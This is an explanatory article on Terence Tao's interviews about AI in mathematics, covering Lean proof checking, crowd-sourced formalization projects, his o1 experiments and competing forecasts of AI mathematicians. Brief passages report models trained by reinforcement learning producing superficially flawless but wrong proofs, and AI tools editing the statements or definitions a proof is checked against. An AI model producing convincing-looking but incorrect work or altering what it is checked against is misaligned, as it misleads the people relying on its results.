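# Terence Tao's interviews on artificial intelligence and mathematics, 2024 to 2026

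## Who Tao is and the computer-checked mathematics he speaks from

Terence Tao is an Australian-born mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who works on number theory, combinatorics, harmonic analysis and partial differential equations. At 13, he became the youngest person ever to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He finished his doctorate at Princeton by 20 and in 2006 received the Fields Medal, the closest equivalent in mathematics to a Nobel Prize. His nickname, the "Mozart of maths", began as an offhand remark by a UCLA colleague two decades ago, according to Graeme Green in *Meet the ‘Mozart of maths’* (2026).

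Journalists ask Tao about AI partly because he is famous and partly because he was talking about computers taking over parts of mathematics long before most of his colleagues. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) recounts a panel in November 2014 at which he predicted that mathematicians might one day work in teams of hundreds, and that computers might check the results in place of human referees. His remarks drew the most incredulity, even though the panel also discussed whether we live in a simulation. He later ran projects of roughly this kind. By the time Bumiller (2026) profiled him in October 2026, in *Why One of the World’s Greatest Mathematicians Is on a ‘War Footing’*, he had accepted a role as his field's unofficial spokesman. He has also worked with AI companies in various collaborations. When his blog carried Ben Green's guest post *Open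 letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026) in September 2026, Tao noted above it that he supported the letter but could not sign it because of those collaborations.

His main interviews on AI are these:

- On 8 June 2024 Scientific American published Christoph Drösser's *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*. The interview had first appeared in the magazine's German sister publication, *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*.
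- In October 2024 *The Atlantic* published Matteo Wong's *We're Entering Uncharted Territory for Math*.
- In June 2025 Lex Fridman released episode 472 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Terence Tao*.
- In February 2026 *The Atlantic* interviewed Tao again.
- On 20 March 2026 Dwarkesh Patel released an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Terence Tao*, which started from Kepler's discovery of the laws of planetary motion.
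- On 16 October 2026 *The New York Times* published Elisabeth Bumiller's profile.
- On 27 October 2026 the British magazine *Prospect* published Graeme Green's.

The AI discussed in these interviews is mostly language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers train a language model on large amounts of text until it can produce plausible text of its own. That text can still be wrong, which is a serious problem in mathematics. In *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, a June 2023 essay for Microsoft, Tao complained that the stylistic signals that had let him "smell out" a hopeless argument were of little use on text from a language model, which had to be read line by line.

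A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early one, and it was a major topic of Wong's interview with Tao the following month. Wong still wrote that AI was "nowhere close to his level", in a passage that the UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024) reproduced. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which they score a system's attempts and strengthen the behaviour that scores well. This works best where a machine can do the scoring. Tao points out in his lecture slides *Math 2.0* (2026) that mathematics is unusually well suited to this, because people agree on what counts as a correct proof and a computer can check one written in the right language.

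### How Lean checks a proof

The language Tao uses is Lean. It is a proof assistant, meaning software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, and mathematicians call the job of rewriting an ordinary proof in such a language formalization. A Lean proof looks like a computer program. Here is a very small one:

```
theorem swap (a b c : Nat) (h : a = b) : a + c = c + b := by
  rw [h]
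  exact Nat.add_comm b c
```

The top line states the claim that, for natural numbers a, b and c, if a equals b (an assumption named h), then a + c equals c + b. The next line uses h to replace a with b, which leaves b + c = c + b to prove. The last line finishes the proof by citing an existing result that the order of addition makes no difference. Each line has to follow from the assumptions, the lines above it or results that Lean has already checked. If the last line is missing, Lean rejects the proof and shows the goal that is still unproved.

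Tao told the Lex Fridman Podcast that using Lean is like explaining a proof to an "extremely pedantic colleague" who asks whether you really meant what you said and what happens if a quantity is zero. Every object needs a type, so the user must specify whether x is a real number, a natural number or a function, which a human reader would infer from context. Tao estimated on the podcast that formalizing a proof took about ten times as long as writing it out normally, the same multiple he had given Scientific American a year earlier.

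Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, which Tao co-wrote, explain how far a Lean check can be trusted. Lean translates the user's code into a much simpler language, and a small program called the kernel checks the translation. (Tao tends to speak loosely of "the compiler" accepting or rejecting a proof.) A mistake in the large, complicated software around the kernel can therefore make a good proof fail, but it should not let a bad one through. Kernel bugs are rare, though people have found some, and independent checkers can check the proof again. The bigger risk is that the statement or one of its definitions is wrong. Lean checks a proof against the statement as typed, so the verified proof would then be worthless, and only human review catches that kind of error. Bolan and colleagues note that some AI tools now edit statements and definitions as well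 as proofs, so the risk remains when AI writes the code.

Formalization stayed out of research for a long time because nobody wanted to rebuild calculus from the axioms for every new theorem. Lean's users dealt with this by building mathlib, a shared library of tens of thousands of proved results. It includes the basic theorems of an undergraduate degree, and anyone can cite a result in a single line. When Drösser asked what had made formal mathematics practical, Tao credited the library and better search engines, and said that computing power was not the bottleneck. Search was still a problem in 2025, since a mathematician might know that a lemma was in mathlib and be unable to find it. Language models helped a little. Tao had GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, suggest the next line as he typed. Its suggestion was exactly right about a quarter of the time and "complete rubbish" about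 half the time.

### Splitting a proof among strangers

Tao is enthusiastic about Lean more because it expands who can work together than because it catches errors. Mathematicians usually check a collaborator's work line by line or rely on knowing the person, and Tao told Scientific American that five collaborators was usually about the maximum. The Lean software checks proofs, so he can accept one from someone he has never met.

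Lean projects divide up the work using a blueprint, which is a very pedantic version of a mathematics paper. Its writers break the argument into small statements, spell out each one in ordinary language, and record which earlier statements it depends on. The statements and their dependencies form a graph. A volunteer can pick one node, assume the few statements it relies on, and prove it in Lean without understanding the rest. The software that Lean users favour links every statement to its Lean code and colours the graph to show what is finished. Tao compares this to the supply chain behind a smartphone, where nobody can build the whole phone and each firm only needs to know its own part.

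His first large example was the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which he proved in 2023 with Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners. It concerns strings of zeros and ones, all of the same length, which are added place by place without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. If A is a collection of these strings, then A + A is the collection of all sums of two of them, and it is usually far bigger than A. They proved that if A + A is at most K times as big as A, then A must have a lot of structure: one can cover it with at most 2K^12 shifted copies of a single subgroup (a collection closed under addition) no larger than A.

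More than 20 people formalized the proof in three weeks. Tao posted lists of open tasks on the Lean community's chat forum, volunteers claimed them first come, first served, and he tracked who had claimed each one. He did not check their contributions line by line. A computer verified the finished formalization in about half an hour.

Then somebody improved the constant from 12 to 11. Making this change on paper is tedious, because the constant runs through the entire argument and any line might depend on its old value. In Lean, Tao changed 12 to 11 in the main theorem and ran the compiler. By his account, about 90% of the code still worked, and Lean marked the broken lines in red. Fixing ten of those might break five others, but the process converged, and the team had a verified proof of the better result within a day or two. Formalization takes perhaps ten times the effort up front, but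 it saves some effort whenever the result changes.

### Twenty-two million small questions

The Freiman–Ruzsa volunteers were translating an existing proof, whereas the Equational Theories Project, which began in September 2024, used Lean on questions whose answers nobody knew. Tao wanted to see whether mathematics could become more experimental, with many people and programs exploring a large space of statements at once. He told Fridman that ordinary code makes that hard because one bug in a stranger's module makes everything unreliable.

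The project's subject was very elementary algebra. A magma is a set with a rule, written ◇, that combines any two of its elements into one. It may obey laws, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x or the associative law x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z, but it doesn't have to. If laws that differ only by relabelling are counted as one, there are 4,694 laws that use ◇ at most four times. For each ordered pair of different laws E and F, one can ask whether every magma that obeys E must also obey F, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 yes-or-no questions.

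Proving that E implies F requires deriving F from E, and disproving it requires an example of a magma that obeys E but not F. For example, averaging is commutative, because the average of x and y is the average of y and x. But it is not associative, because averaging 0 with 0 and the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1. Commutativity therefore does not imply associativity. Most of the questions are about this hard. Tao thought an undergraduate would have a decent chance at a typical one, and that perhaps a hundred were really difficult. The obstacle was the number of questions. Tao said earlier work had handled at most about 15 laws, though the project's paper cites an earlier study that handled 60.

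More than fifty people took part, and 34 of them are listed as authors on the paper. They finished on 14 April 2025, with every answer resting on proofs that Lean had checked. (In the Fridman podcast, released in June, Tao says that two cases remain and that he was working on them that morning, so they probably recorded it in early April or before.) About 37% of the implications turned out to be true. Many follow from others, because if E implies F and F implies G, then E implies G. So only 10,657 of the roughly 8.2 million true implications needed their own proofs. The false ones took more ingenuity. Computers could refute most of them by trying small multiplication tables or simple formulas such as x ◇ y = ax + by, but about two dozen needed delicate, individual constructions. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. The project also asked which implications hold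 for finite magmas, and settled all but one case and its mirror image, which the paper still listed as open in December 2025.

Modern AI did very little of this work. Most of it was done by automated theorem provers, an older kind of program that searches for proofs by fixed logical rules and has no language model in it. Some participants had hoped early on that language models would generate many of the proofs. Instead, the models wrote code for the project's websites and completed lines of Lean, and on one occasion ChatGPT guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every question about one law. Bolan and colleagues report that on most of the difficult cases, the models suggested nothing useful that the humans had not already thought of.

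A small neural network did better at a different task, predicting answers it had not seen. The team trained it on part of the answers, and it predicted the rest with 99.7% accuracy, or 99.3% when trained on only 1% of them. Its predictions could help choose where a theorem prover searches first, but they are not proofs, and 99.7% accuracy across the whole table would still mean about 66,000 wrong answers.

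The project's success is strong evidence that Lean lets strangers rely on each other's work, but much weaker evidence that most research could be run this way. The organisers chose the problem because it suited a large group of contributors. Its pieces were independent, it required little background knowledge, and anyone could see how many questions were left. Tao told Fridman that only a few mathematical projects could currently be divided up like this. The language models that performed poorly were those publicly available in 2024 and early 2025.

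### The 2023 forecast

Tao had expected a good deal more from AI, and fairly soon. His essay for Microsoft appeared on 12 June 2023 in the *AI Anthology*, a collection edited by Eric Horvitz, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In one experiment with that model, Tao gave it the opening pages of a recent mathematics preprint and got back half a dozen intelligent questions that an expert might ask at a talk. He thought AI could already offer a working mathematician suggestive hints and promising leads. Even its nonsense often included the relevant concepts, and with effort an expert could turn some of it into a correct and original argument.

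He then predicted that the AI of about 2026, "when used properly, will be a trustworthy co-author" on research mathematics and in "many other fields as well". The year was a rough guess (he wrote "say, 2026-level AI"). Besides proper use, the prediction depended on people connecting the AI to internet search, symbolic mathematics packages and formal proof verifiers such as Lean. He did not say how much of a paper a co-author would have to contribute.

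## The 2024 interviews: AI as co-pilot and research assistant

A year after predicting a "trustworthy co-author" by about 2026, Tao gave Scientific American a forecast that was more modest and slightly later. The interviewer, Christoph Drösser, had spoken to Tony Wu and Christian Szegedy, two AI researchers who had recently co-founded the company xAI with Elon Musk and others. They told him that within two to three years machines would have "solved" mathematics in the sense in which they have solved chess, meaning that they would be better than any human at finding proofs. (Strictly speaking, nobody has solved chess. Computers just play it far better than people do.)

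Tao replied that in three years AI would be useful to mathematicians as "a great co-pilot". He described a small role, in which the AI offers to prove a step that looks true when a mathematician gets stuck on it, while the mathematician still chooses the theorem and plans the argument. Tao did not expect mathematics to be solved, though he allowed that another major breakthrough in AI could make it possible. He called Wu and Szegedy's time frame "maybe a little bit aggressive". Even if AI did master today's mathematics, he said, people would move on to "a higher type of mathematics". The two forecasts cover almost the same period, roughly mid-2026 to mid-2027, but differ on how much of the work AI would be doing by then.

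### The case for a superhuman mathematician

Wu and Szegedy had been working towards this for years. Semafor's *Elon Musk threw nine figure promises at top AI researchers*, published the week xAI launched, reported that Szegedy had led a project at Google to create an "automated mathematician" and that Wu, a colleague there, had spoken of wanting to "solve mathematics".

Szegedy (2019) gives the fullest version of the argument in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*. He predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade, and thought the best route was to build a superhuman mathematician first. This system would need to learn autoformalization, which means reading ordinary mathematical writing and formalizing it without human help. People have formalized only a tiny part of mathematics, so a system would soon run out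 of material if it learned from formal proofs alone. Autoformalization would let it learn from the whole literature.

Szegedy expected translation and reasoning to improve each other. When a paper left out the proof of a step because experts would find it obvious, the system would translate the step into a formal statement and try to prove it. If it succeeded, it would have a new checked proof to train on, without human marking. Better reasoning would let it fill larger gaps and so use more papers, which would give it more to practise on. His main precedent was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned go, chess and shogi entirely by playing against itself, and in a few days rediscovered what had taken human players centuries to learn.

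Szegedy acknowledged that proving theorems differs from playing games. Almost every game of go ends with a winner, which gives the program clear feedback, and its opponent improves at the same rate as it does. A theorem prover has no opponent to set it problems of the right difficulty, and when a proof attempt fails, it is very hard to tell how much credit the attempt deserves. Mathematics is also spread over many loosely connected fields, and he wrote that learning the skills for all of them might be "much harder, if not impossible". His feedback loop could also fail if the system trained on its own mistranslations and so produced worse ones.

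Three years later there was some evidence that the loop could start. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Szegedy and their colleagues showed that language models could translate some mathematical statements into formal ones without training for the task, and that the translations were useful for training a theorem prover. Szegedy later moved his target date for a superhuman AI mathematician from about 2029 to 2026. In 2020 he had also argued, more crudely, that since computers beat people at chess in the 1990s and at go in the 2010s, they should beat them at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that this first seemed like a joke because it rested on two data points, but calls the estimate conservative.

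### Why Tao expected less

Mathematicians usually attack a famous conjecture by breaking it into smaller pieces, but Tao pointed out that the pieces are often harder than the original. For example, to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, it would be enough to prove that for every even number, infinitely many pairs of primes differ by that number. This reduction is valid, but it doesn't help because the new problem includes the old one. Finding a useful reduction requires judging which unproved statements are within reach. Wu and Szegedy needed AI to be better than humans at this, and Tao said it had shown no sign of being so.

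Drösser suggested that an AI familiar with every field might notice connections that specialists miss. Tao found the idea exciting but the results poor. His impression was that, of ten suggestions, one might be interesting and nine "rubbish", which he called "almost worse than random". One good idea in ten would be an excellent rate if mathematicians could rule out the bad ones quickly. Lean can't do this because it only checks proofs, and a mathematician could lose a week finding out that a suggestion to look at another field leads nowhere.

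Tao's other reason was a shortage of data. All the mathematics ever published is small compared with what a language model trains on, and the formalized part is far smaller. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, estimated for Semafor that there were about 10 million lines of formalized mathematics, compared with the trillions of lines of human language used to train ChatGPT. Mathematicians also publish a condensed version of the proof that worked and leave out the failed attempts. Tao thought the "really precious" data for an AI came from attempts that didn't quite work but that someone knew how to fix. He joked that GPT ought to sit through graduate school, since mathematicians pass this knowledge on in conversation, in lectures and when advising students.

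He gave an example that December at an event with Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research. The company later posted the event as *The Future of Math with o1 Reasoning* (2025). Sometimes Tao prepares a proof for a class, finds at the board that it doesn't work, and has to repair it while the students watch. Students have told him these were his most valuable classes. Drösser had proposed that mathematicians register their attempts in advance, as medical researchers register trials. Tao said mathematics had no such culture, but he imagined a funder in 2040 paying for "some fancy AI Lean" on condition that the user let it record every failure.

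Tao's argument depends heavily on whether the failures have to be human ones. Chen agreed with him that correct examples are not enough, but proposed letting a model learn from its own mistakes through reinforcement learning. A developer can generate as many of those as it is willing to pay for. This seriously weakens Tao's argument wherever a computer can score the attempt, as it can with a Lean proof or a numerical answer. The argument is stronger for the judgment Tao had described earlier, because no program can quickly score a decision to spend the next month on one lemma instead of another.

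### Theorems by the thousand

Tao thought AI would change mathematicians' daily work, even if they stayed in charge. He told Drösser that mathematicians work like craftsmen who carefully paint one wooden doll and then pick up the next, while other disciplines have mass production. He thought that with AI, they could prove hundreds or thousands of theorems at a time, and could often ask whether a statement is true before deciding whether to care about it.

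That only works if checking is quick, and in 2024 it was not. Formalizing one of his own recent results would have taken Tao a month, so he preferred to wait for better tools. He expected that formalizing a proof would one day take only about twice as long as writing it normally, and eventually less time, at which point there would be no reason not to formalize everything. The mathematician would explain the proof to a language model, which would write the paper and the Lean code together and offer to submit the result to a journal.

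Szegedy had written that there was no known way to steer an automatic search towards interesting theorems. Tao envisaged people still deciding which theorems are worth having when they are produced in bulk, and also taking on several new jobs. Project managers would break up a large problem and delegate the pieces, and they would need people skills more than a grasp of all the mathematics. Other people would train AI on particular areas. He compared this division of work to journalism, where editors, reporters and business staff have different skills.

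He also expected "an industry of people" who extract insight from AI proofs that seem to offer none. Drösser had worried that people would stop understanding mathematics if they left it to machines. Tao answered that mathematicians can still experiment on an ugly proof. If it uses ten hypotheses, they can delete one and see whether the proof still works. Lean makes such experiments easy, as the change of constant in the Freiman–Ruzsa proof had shown.

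Tao gave a date only for AI becoming a co-pilot. He said it would be "many years" before 20 people and a number of AIs jointly proved a big theorem. He said humans would still direct the work "at least for now", but "maybe in 50 years things will be different".

### The o1 test

Three months later Tao tried an early version of OpenAI's o1 and described three experiments in a post on the social network Mastodon.

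Tao first asked a vaguely worded question that one could answer by recognizing that Cramer's theorem applied. An earlier GPT model had mentioned some relevant concepts but made up the details. The new model identified the theorem and gave a perfectly good answer.

Tao next gave o1 a hard problem in complex analysis (calculus with complex numbers). With many hints, it reached a correct and well-written solution, but it did not come up with the key ideas itself and made some serious mistakes. Tao told *The Atlantic* that in such a session he gave a hint, and the model ignored it and tried something else, which failed. When he pointed this out, it apologized, did as he asked reasonably well, and got stuck again. He said it could do the routine parts but was "very unimaginative". In the post, he compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student".

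For the last experiment, Tao asked o1 to start formalizing a proof that one form of the prime number theorem (which describes how primes thin out among large numbers) follows from another. The model only had to split the proof into smaller lemmas and state each in Lean. Its plan was sensible, but its code had several errors, which Tao attributed to out-of-date information about Lean and mathlib.

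Tao thought one or two more rounds of improvement, with links to other software, might make the model equivalent to a competent graduate student and so of real use in research. These were a few trials by one expert, who already knew the solution to the complex analysis problem when he gave the hints. They are better evidence of what o1 could do with Tao's help than of what it could do for a mathematician who was also stuck.

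The graduate-student phrase went viral, and Tao regretted it. He changed the wording to a "static simulation of" a graduate student and apologized for implying that students have a single, fixed level of competence. Someone who is slow at assigned calculations may be very creative or explain things well, and may become good at the calculations in a few years. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, had raised a similar problem with Szegedy's forecast of human-level reasoning, asking in *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* whether there is exactly one human level.

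Tao told *The Atlantic* that he had meant to rate o1 only as a research assistant who works through the tedious steps of a project. He has more patience with a student who fails completely than with a model, because the student can learn from the failure. A model may accept a correction and then return to its old approach, and a new session starts without the correction. He said his feedback on GPT-4 might make up 0.00001 percent of the training data for GPT-5.

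That is a fair description of one model, but developers keep replacing their models, and a mathematician who upgrades gets a better assistant without having taught it anything. Tao's own forecast that AI would reach the level of a competent student in one or two iterations relied on such upgrades.

### Inspired guesses and industrial mathematics

Tao concluded that people and AI are good at different things. AI can turn billions of pieces of data into one good answer, while humans can look at ten observations and make "really inspired guesses". He thought it inefficient to duplicate what humans already do well, and said that at the frontier "we will always need humans and AI". The word "always" makes this a much stronger claim than any he had made to Drösser, and the failings of a 2024 model are weak evidence for it.

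Tao also used chess as an example, but to make nearly the opposite point from Wu and Szegedy. Computers overtook people at chess long ago, and the game is thriving. A reasonably good player can guess at promising moves and have an engine check 20 moves ahead. Tao imagined a mathematician similarly asking "What if I try this approach?" and getting an answer without hours of work. The comparison is less comforting than he made it sound. Engines don't need human help to win, and chess survives because people enjoy playing and watching it. Mathematics could survive as a pastime in the same way, but universities employ mathematicians partly because nobody else can produce the proofs.

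Tao most wanted to use AI for a kind of mathematics that "doesn't really exist" yet. In the traditional picture, one or two people are "locked away in the attic for seven years" with a very hard problem. He did not expect much success from giving AI the hardest problems, a judgment that became outdated in autumn 2026, and humans were already working on them anyway. He preferred to have AI and large groups of people work on thousands of easier questions, as in the Equational Theories Project, which he had launched days earlier. He called this "industrial-scale mathematics". The individual results might be shallow, but there would be far more of them. His model was genetics, where sequencing one organism's genome used to take a whole PhD. Geneticists now sequence entire populations and can ask questions that made no sense before.

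He had some historical support. Six hundred years ago mathematicians compiled tables of sines and cosines for navigators, and 150 years ago mathematicians were useful mainly for solving partial differential equations. Computers now do both, and mathematicians have found other problems. But in both cases computers took over calculation, and people still did the proofs. Wu and Szegedy were predicting that machines would take over the proofs as well, and it is not obvious what mathematicians would do next.

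### Harris's objection to the factory

Tao made much the same case in a July 2024 lecture at London's Science Museum and in an article, "Machine-Assisted Proof", for the January 2025 issue of the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. Szegedy said in response to the article that Tao was forward-looking for a mathematician but still out of touch with what was about to happen. Harris quotes this in *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*, a post on his newsletter Silicon Reckoner. Harris himself grants that Tao makes "a pretty good case" for the technology but objects that Tao leaves out who controls it.

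Harris first objects that Tao took the phrase "project manager" from business when he could have borrowed a term from an orchestra or a dance company. He also objects to Tao's claim that automation will come "as technology advances", because technology companies and their investors decide what to build and expect a large return. Harris compares Tao's proposal to the work of Gaspard de Prony, who organized the calculation of logarithm tables as a pyramid, with a mass of workers at the bottom adding and subtracting. De Prony marvelled that the workers with "the most limited intelligence" made the fewest errors. Harris fears that dividing up mathematics will likewise make work duller for most people and give control to whoever owns the machines. He would also require anyone proposing to mechanize mathematics to state the energy and water it would use and the carbon it would emit, which Tao's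 article does not discuss.

At the OpenAI event, Tao listed what a mathematician has to do now: find a good question, learn the literature, try arguments, do the computations, check them, write everything up, give talks and apply for grants. Having to do all of this puts a lot of people off. If the tasks could be shared out, someone who was good at spotting patterns could contribute without being good at proofs, and amateurs could take part as they do in astronomy, where they discover comets. Asked whether mathematics would lose its beauty, Tao compared AI to the calculator, which took away some of people's feel for numbers but gave them a different one. He said some mathematicians would go on crafting proofs by hand, and he didn't think AI would take over completely "for many decades".

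His answer on ownership is less developed. In the London lecture he conceded that academics cannot compete with private industry to develop the biggest models. He wanted research into lightweight models that would run on a computer in a lab, and suggested public funding for it.

De Prony's pyramid is a poor match for the projects Tao had run. The volunteers chose their own tasks, nobody's wages depended on the work, and the software was free. But those projects used very little modern AI. If a company's model does most of the proving, the company can raise the price or withdraw the model, and mathematicians who have reorganized their work around it will have little say. Tao's remedy helps only if the models that fit in a lab are good enough to replace the company's.

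## The 2025 Lex Fridman podcast: what AI still lacked

In the projects Tao described in 2024, people chose the problems and planned the arguments, and AI filled in steps. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, released in June 2025, Fridman asked him what kept AI from doing harder work. Fridman's example was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, and scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal level.

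Tao admired the work but pointed out that the system had advantages over the teenagers. Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), DeepMind's announcement of a later system, confirms that in 2024 the computation took two to three days and that experts first translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean. Tao thought it fair that DeepMind gave itself full marks for proofs a computer had verified, but he said the approach didn't scale if one high-school solution took three days of Google's server time.

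### How errors compound

Tao's reason was that the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of steps. If a language model goes wrong at 10% of steps, he said, it is "extremely unlikely" to reach the end of a 20-step proof. If each step fails independently, the chance of reaching the end is 0.9^20, or about 12%, for 20 steps and about 1 in 38,000 for 100 steps.

Checking each step greatly improves these odds. Suppose a checker catches every wrong step and the model retries it, with the second attempt independent of the first. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time, so the 20-step proof succeeds with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. The table extends this example to longer proofs and a second retry.

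| Retries allowed per step | 20-step proof succeeds | 100-step proof succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0.003% |
| One | 82% | 37% |
| Two | 98% | 90% |

Real models would do worse than this, because a model that misunderstands a step will often misunderstand it again. Lean can also check only what is written in Lean, and Tao called translation from ordinary language "extremely hard". A small mistake that readers would forgive in English makes the whole text nonsense in a formal language.

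Tao was talking about steps that go in the wrong direction. Such steps can still be valid, in which case no proof checker will catch them. Lean, for example, will accept a true lemma that is useless.

### The sense of smell

Tao said that AI "really struggles" with knowing when it has made a wrong turn. A model might propose splitting a problem into two parts. This works if the problem is simple and the model is lucky. More often, as he had said in 2024, the parts are harder than the original problem. A good mathematician can look at the two parts before attempting either and judge whether they are easier than the original and still likely to be true. Tao called this ability a sense of smell, and said it wasn't clear how to give it to an AI.

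Chess and Go programs can already recognize promising positions. AlphaZero can rate a position as good for White without being able to explain why, and this lets it plan. Tao thought that an AI able to recognize promising proof strategies in the same way could "maybe start competing" with human mathematicians. But, as Szegedy had noted, a program learns much less from a failed proof attempt than from a lost game. The failure doesn't show whether the strategy was hopeless or one lemma short of working.

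The same sense makes Tao suspicious when an argument is going too well. If someone blindfolded you in New York, drove you around for a few hours, and took off the blindfold in Beijing, you might not know what had happened, but you should be suspicious because you never crossed an ocean. Tao can name the equivalent obstacle for the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. One could remove every twin by deleting a well-chosen fraction of the primes, perhaps 0.01%, and the remaining primes would still pass the usual statistical tests. Any argument that works equally well on the edited list must therefore be wrong.

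Human judgment can also fail, as one of Tao's own stories shows. After two months of work on a hard problem about differential equations, he and four colleagues believed they had solved it. While writing up the solution, one of them noticed that they had estimated only 12 of the 13 terms in an expansion, and the missing term was worse than the other 12 put together. They had already put so much work into the problem that they kept going, and after two years they found a different approach that worked. Tao said they would have given up early if they hadn't at first believed they had solved it.

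### Herding cats

Mathematicians also use a sense of smell when they read other people's proofs, and Tao repeated his 2023 complaint that it fails on text from AI. The proofs can look "superficially flawless", and the errors he eventually found were often ones no human would have made. He partly blamed reinforcement learning, for training models to produce text that looks correct. This explanation is plausible for proofs in ordinary language, where a good imitation may fool the grader, but much less so for Lean proofs, because Lean's kernel checks only whether the logic is valid.

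Tao had tried steering models towards proofs he already knew. When he suggested a tool, the model would start using it and then go back to the one it had chosen before. Eventually he could force it to produce the proof he wanted, but it was "like herding cats", and he also had to check the output and argue about the mistakes. He found this more exhausting than working alone.

Tao had made much the same complaint about o1 in 2024. Then too, he knew the answer beforehand, so the AI could only slow him down, and any departure from his approach counted as a failure, even if the model's own approach might have worked.

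Tao had in mind a better kind of collaboration, like the one Timothy Gowers imagined in 2000. Gowers wrote a conversation between a mathematician and a computer assistant of about 25 years later, in which either could suggest an idea. The assistant might report that it had checked the first hundred cases, or interrupt because the pattern failed at 46.

### When formalizing becomes the easy option

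Fridman asked whether there would be a "phase shift" after which working with AI no longer felt like herding cats. Tao said he believed so, and gave formalization as an example. Reducing the effort of formalizing a proof from ten times that of writing it by hand to nine, eight or seven times would be "no big deal", he said, but one day formalizing would take less effort than writing by hand. In 2024 he had predicted that mathematicians would formalize everything once that happened, and he now expected the change to be sudden.

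The argument is persuasive because the author does the extra work of formalization, while most of the benefit goes to referees and to later mathematicians who want to rely on the result. Gradual improvement changes little until formalizing saves the author more time than it takes, at which point many people could switch at once.

Tao compared this to LaTeX, the typesetting language that practically all mathematicians use. They used to write papers on typewriters and various word processors. Then LaTeX became easier than the alternatives, and they switched within a few years. (The comparison isn't exact. LaTeX will happily typeset a false proof, so switching to it never required anyone to repair an argument.)

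Tao expected journals to offer faster refereeing for formalized papers. Referees would comment on the importance of the result and its place in the literature, and worry much less about whether it was correct. This would be useful because papers are getting longer and it is increasingly hard to find anyone to referee the long ones properly.

### A conjecture within the decade

Fridman also asked how soon AI could collaborate on a proof that wins a Fields Medal. Tao replied that it depended on the level of collaboration. Autocomplete had already saved him five or ten minutes on a proof by correctly suggesting the second of three cases after he wrote out the first. Fridman said he meant AI doing half the work and offered 20, 50 or 100 years as possible answers, but Tao didn't choose any of them.

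Tao recalled his printed forecast for 2026, which he now described as research-level papers written in collaboration with AI. When Fridman asked whether the AI would supply some of the ideas, Tao said "maybe not the ideas", but at least some of the computations and verifications. He thought this had already happened. This forecast is much easier to meet than one of the "trustworthy co-author" he wrote about in 2023, since few people would make someone a co-author for checking calculations.

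Tao guessed that AI could replicate "30, 40%" of a mathematician's skills. This meant that AI could fill gaps, not that it could do 30 or 40% of a project. For example, Tao is not a professional programmer, and AI made coding in Python much less annoying for him. He expected it to be good at trying 20 standard techniques on an equation and reporting what happened, or at using the solution to one problem to attack a hundred similar ones.

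Literature searches were less reliable. If Tao asked for papers containing a lemma, he might get six, of which one was relevant, one was real but irrelevant and four did not exist. He thought developers could fix this within a few years. He compared the current situation to self-driving cars, where a system that works 80% of the time is still not good enough.

Fridman asked Tao what AI headline would really surprise him, and suggested a Fields Medal or a moment like AlphaZero's. Tao said that "this decade" he could see AI proposing a conjecture that connects two subjects people had thought unrelated and has a real chance of being correct and meaningful.

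This forecast is surprisingly bold, given that Tao had just said AI had no sense of smell. Conjectures are easy to produce, but deciding which ones are worth pursuing is hard and takes the same kind of judgment as choosing a proof strategy. Tao acknowledged that current models struggled. They had difficulty even rediscovering old laws of physics from data, and if a model did produce Boyle's law, the law might already have been in its training data. He also mentioned again the lack of data on failed attempts, this time referring to conjectures that people proposed, found to be wrong and then repaired.

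### Perelman, Riemann and a computer made of water

Tao used the proof of the Poincaré conjecture as his example of what he thought AI could not do. On the surface of a sphere, you can shrink any loop to a point. On a doughnut, a loop that goes around the hole gets stuck. Among surfaces of finite size without edges, only the sphere and its deformed versions let every loop shrink to a point. Henri Poincaré asked whether the same is true one dimension higher.

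Richard Hamilton proposed using an equation to smooth out a crumpled space, much as air smooths out a crumpled balloon. But the space could pinch or knot as it changed. Grigori Perelman worked on the problem for seven years, mostly alone. He introduced new quantities, somewhat like energy, that made the equation manageable at every scale. He then classified everything that could go wrong and showed how to cut out the bad parts.

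Tao said that a language model might at best suggest Perelman's idea as one of hundreds of things to try, and that the rest would be dead ends that each took months to rule out. If each took three months, a mathematician with 99 wrong ideas on the list would need almost 25 years to rule them all out. Tao thought Perelman must have had some sense that he was on the right track. But this reasoning applies only if people have to rule out the ideas themselves. If thousands of copies of an AI can explore them at once, a list with one good idea in a hundred becomes very valuable.

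Tao considered the Riemann hypothesis even further away. It is roughly the claim that the primes behave as randomly as possible in questions that involve only multiplication. In an opinion poll, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of people asked, so halving it requires asking four times as many. If the hypothesis is true, a certain average over the primes settles down at the same kind of rate.

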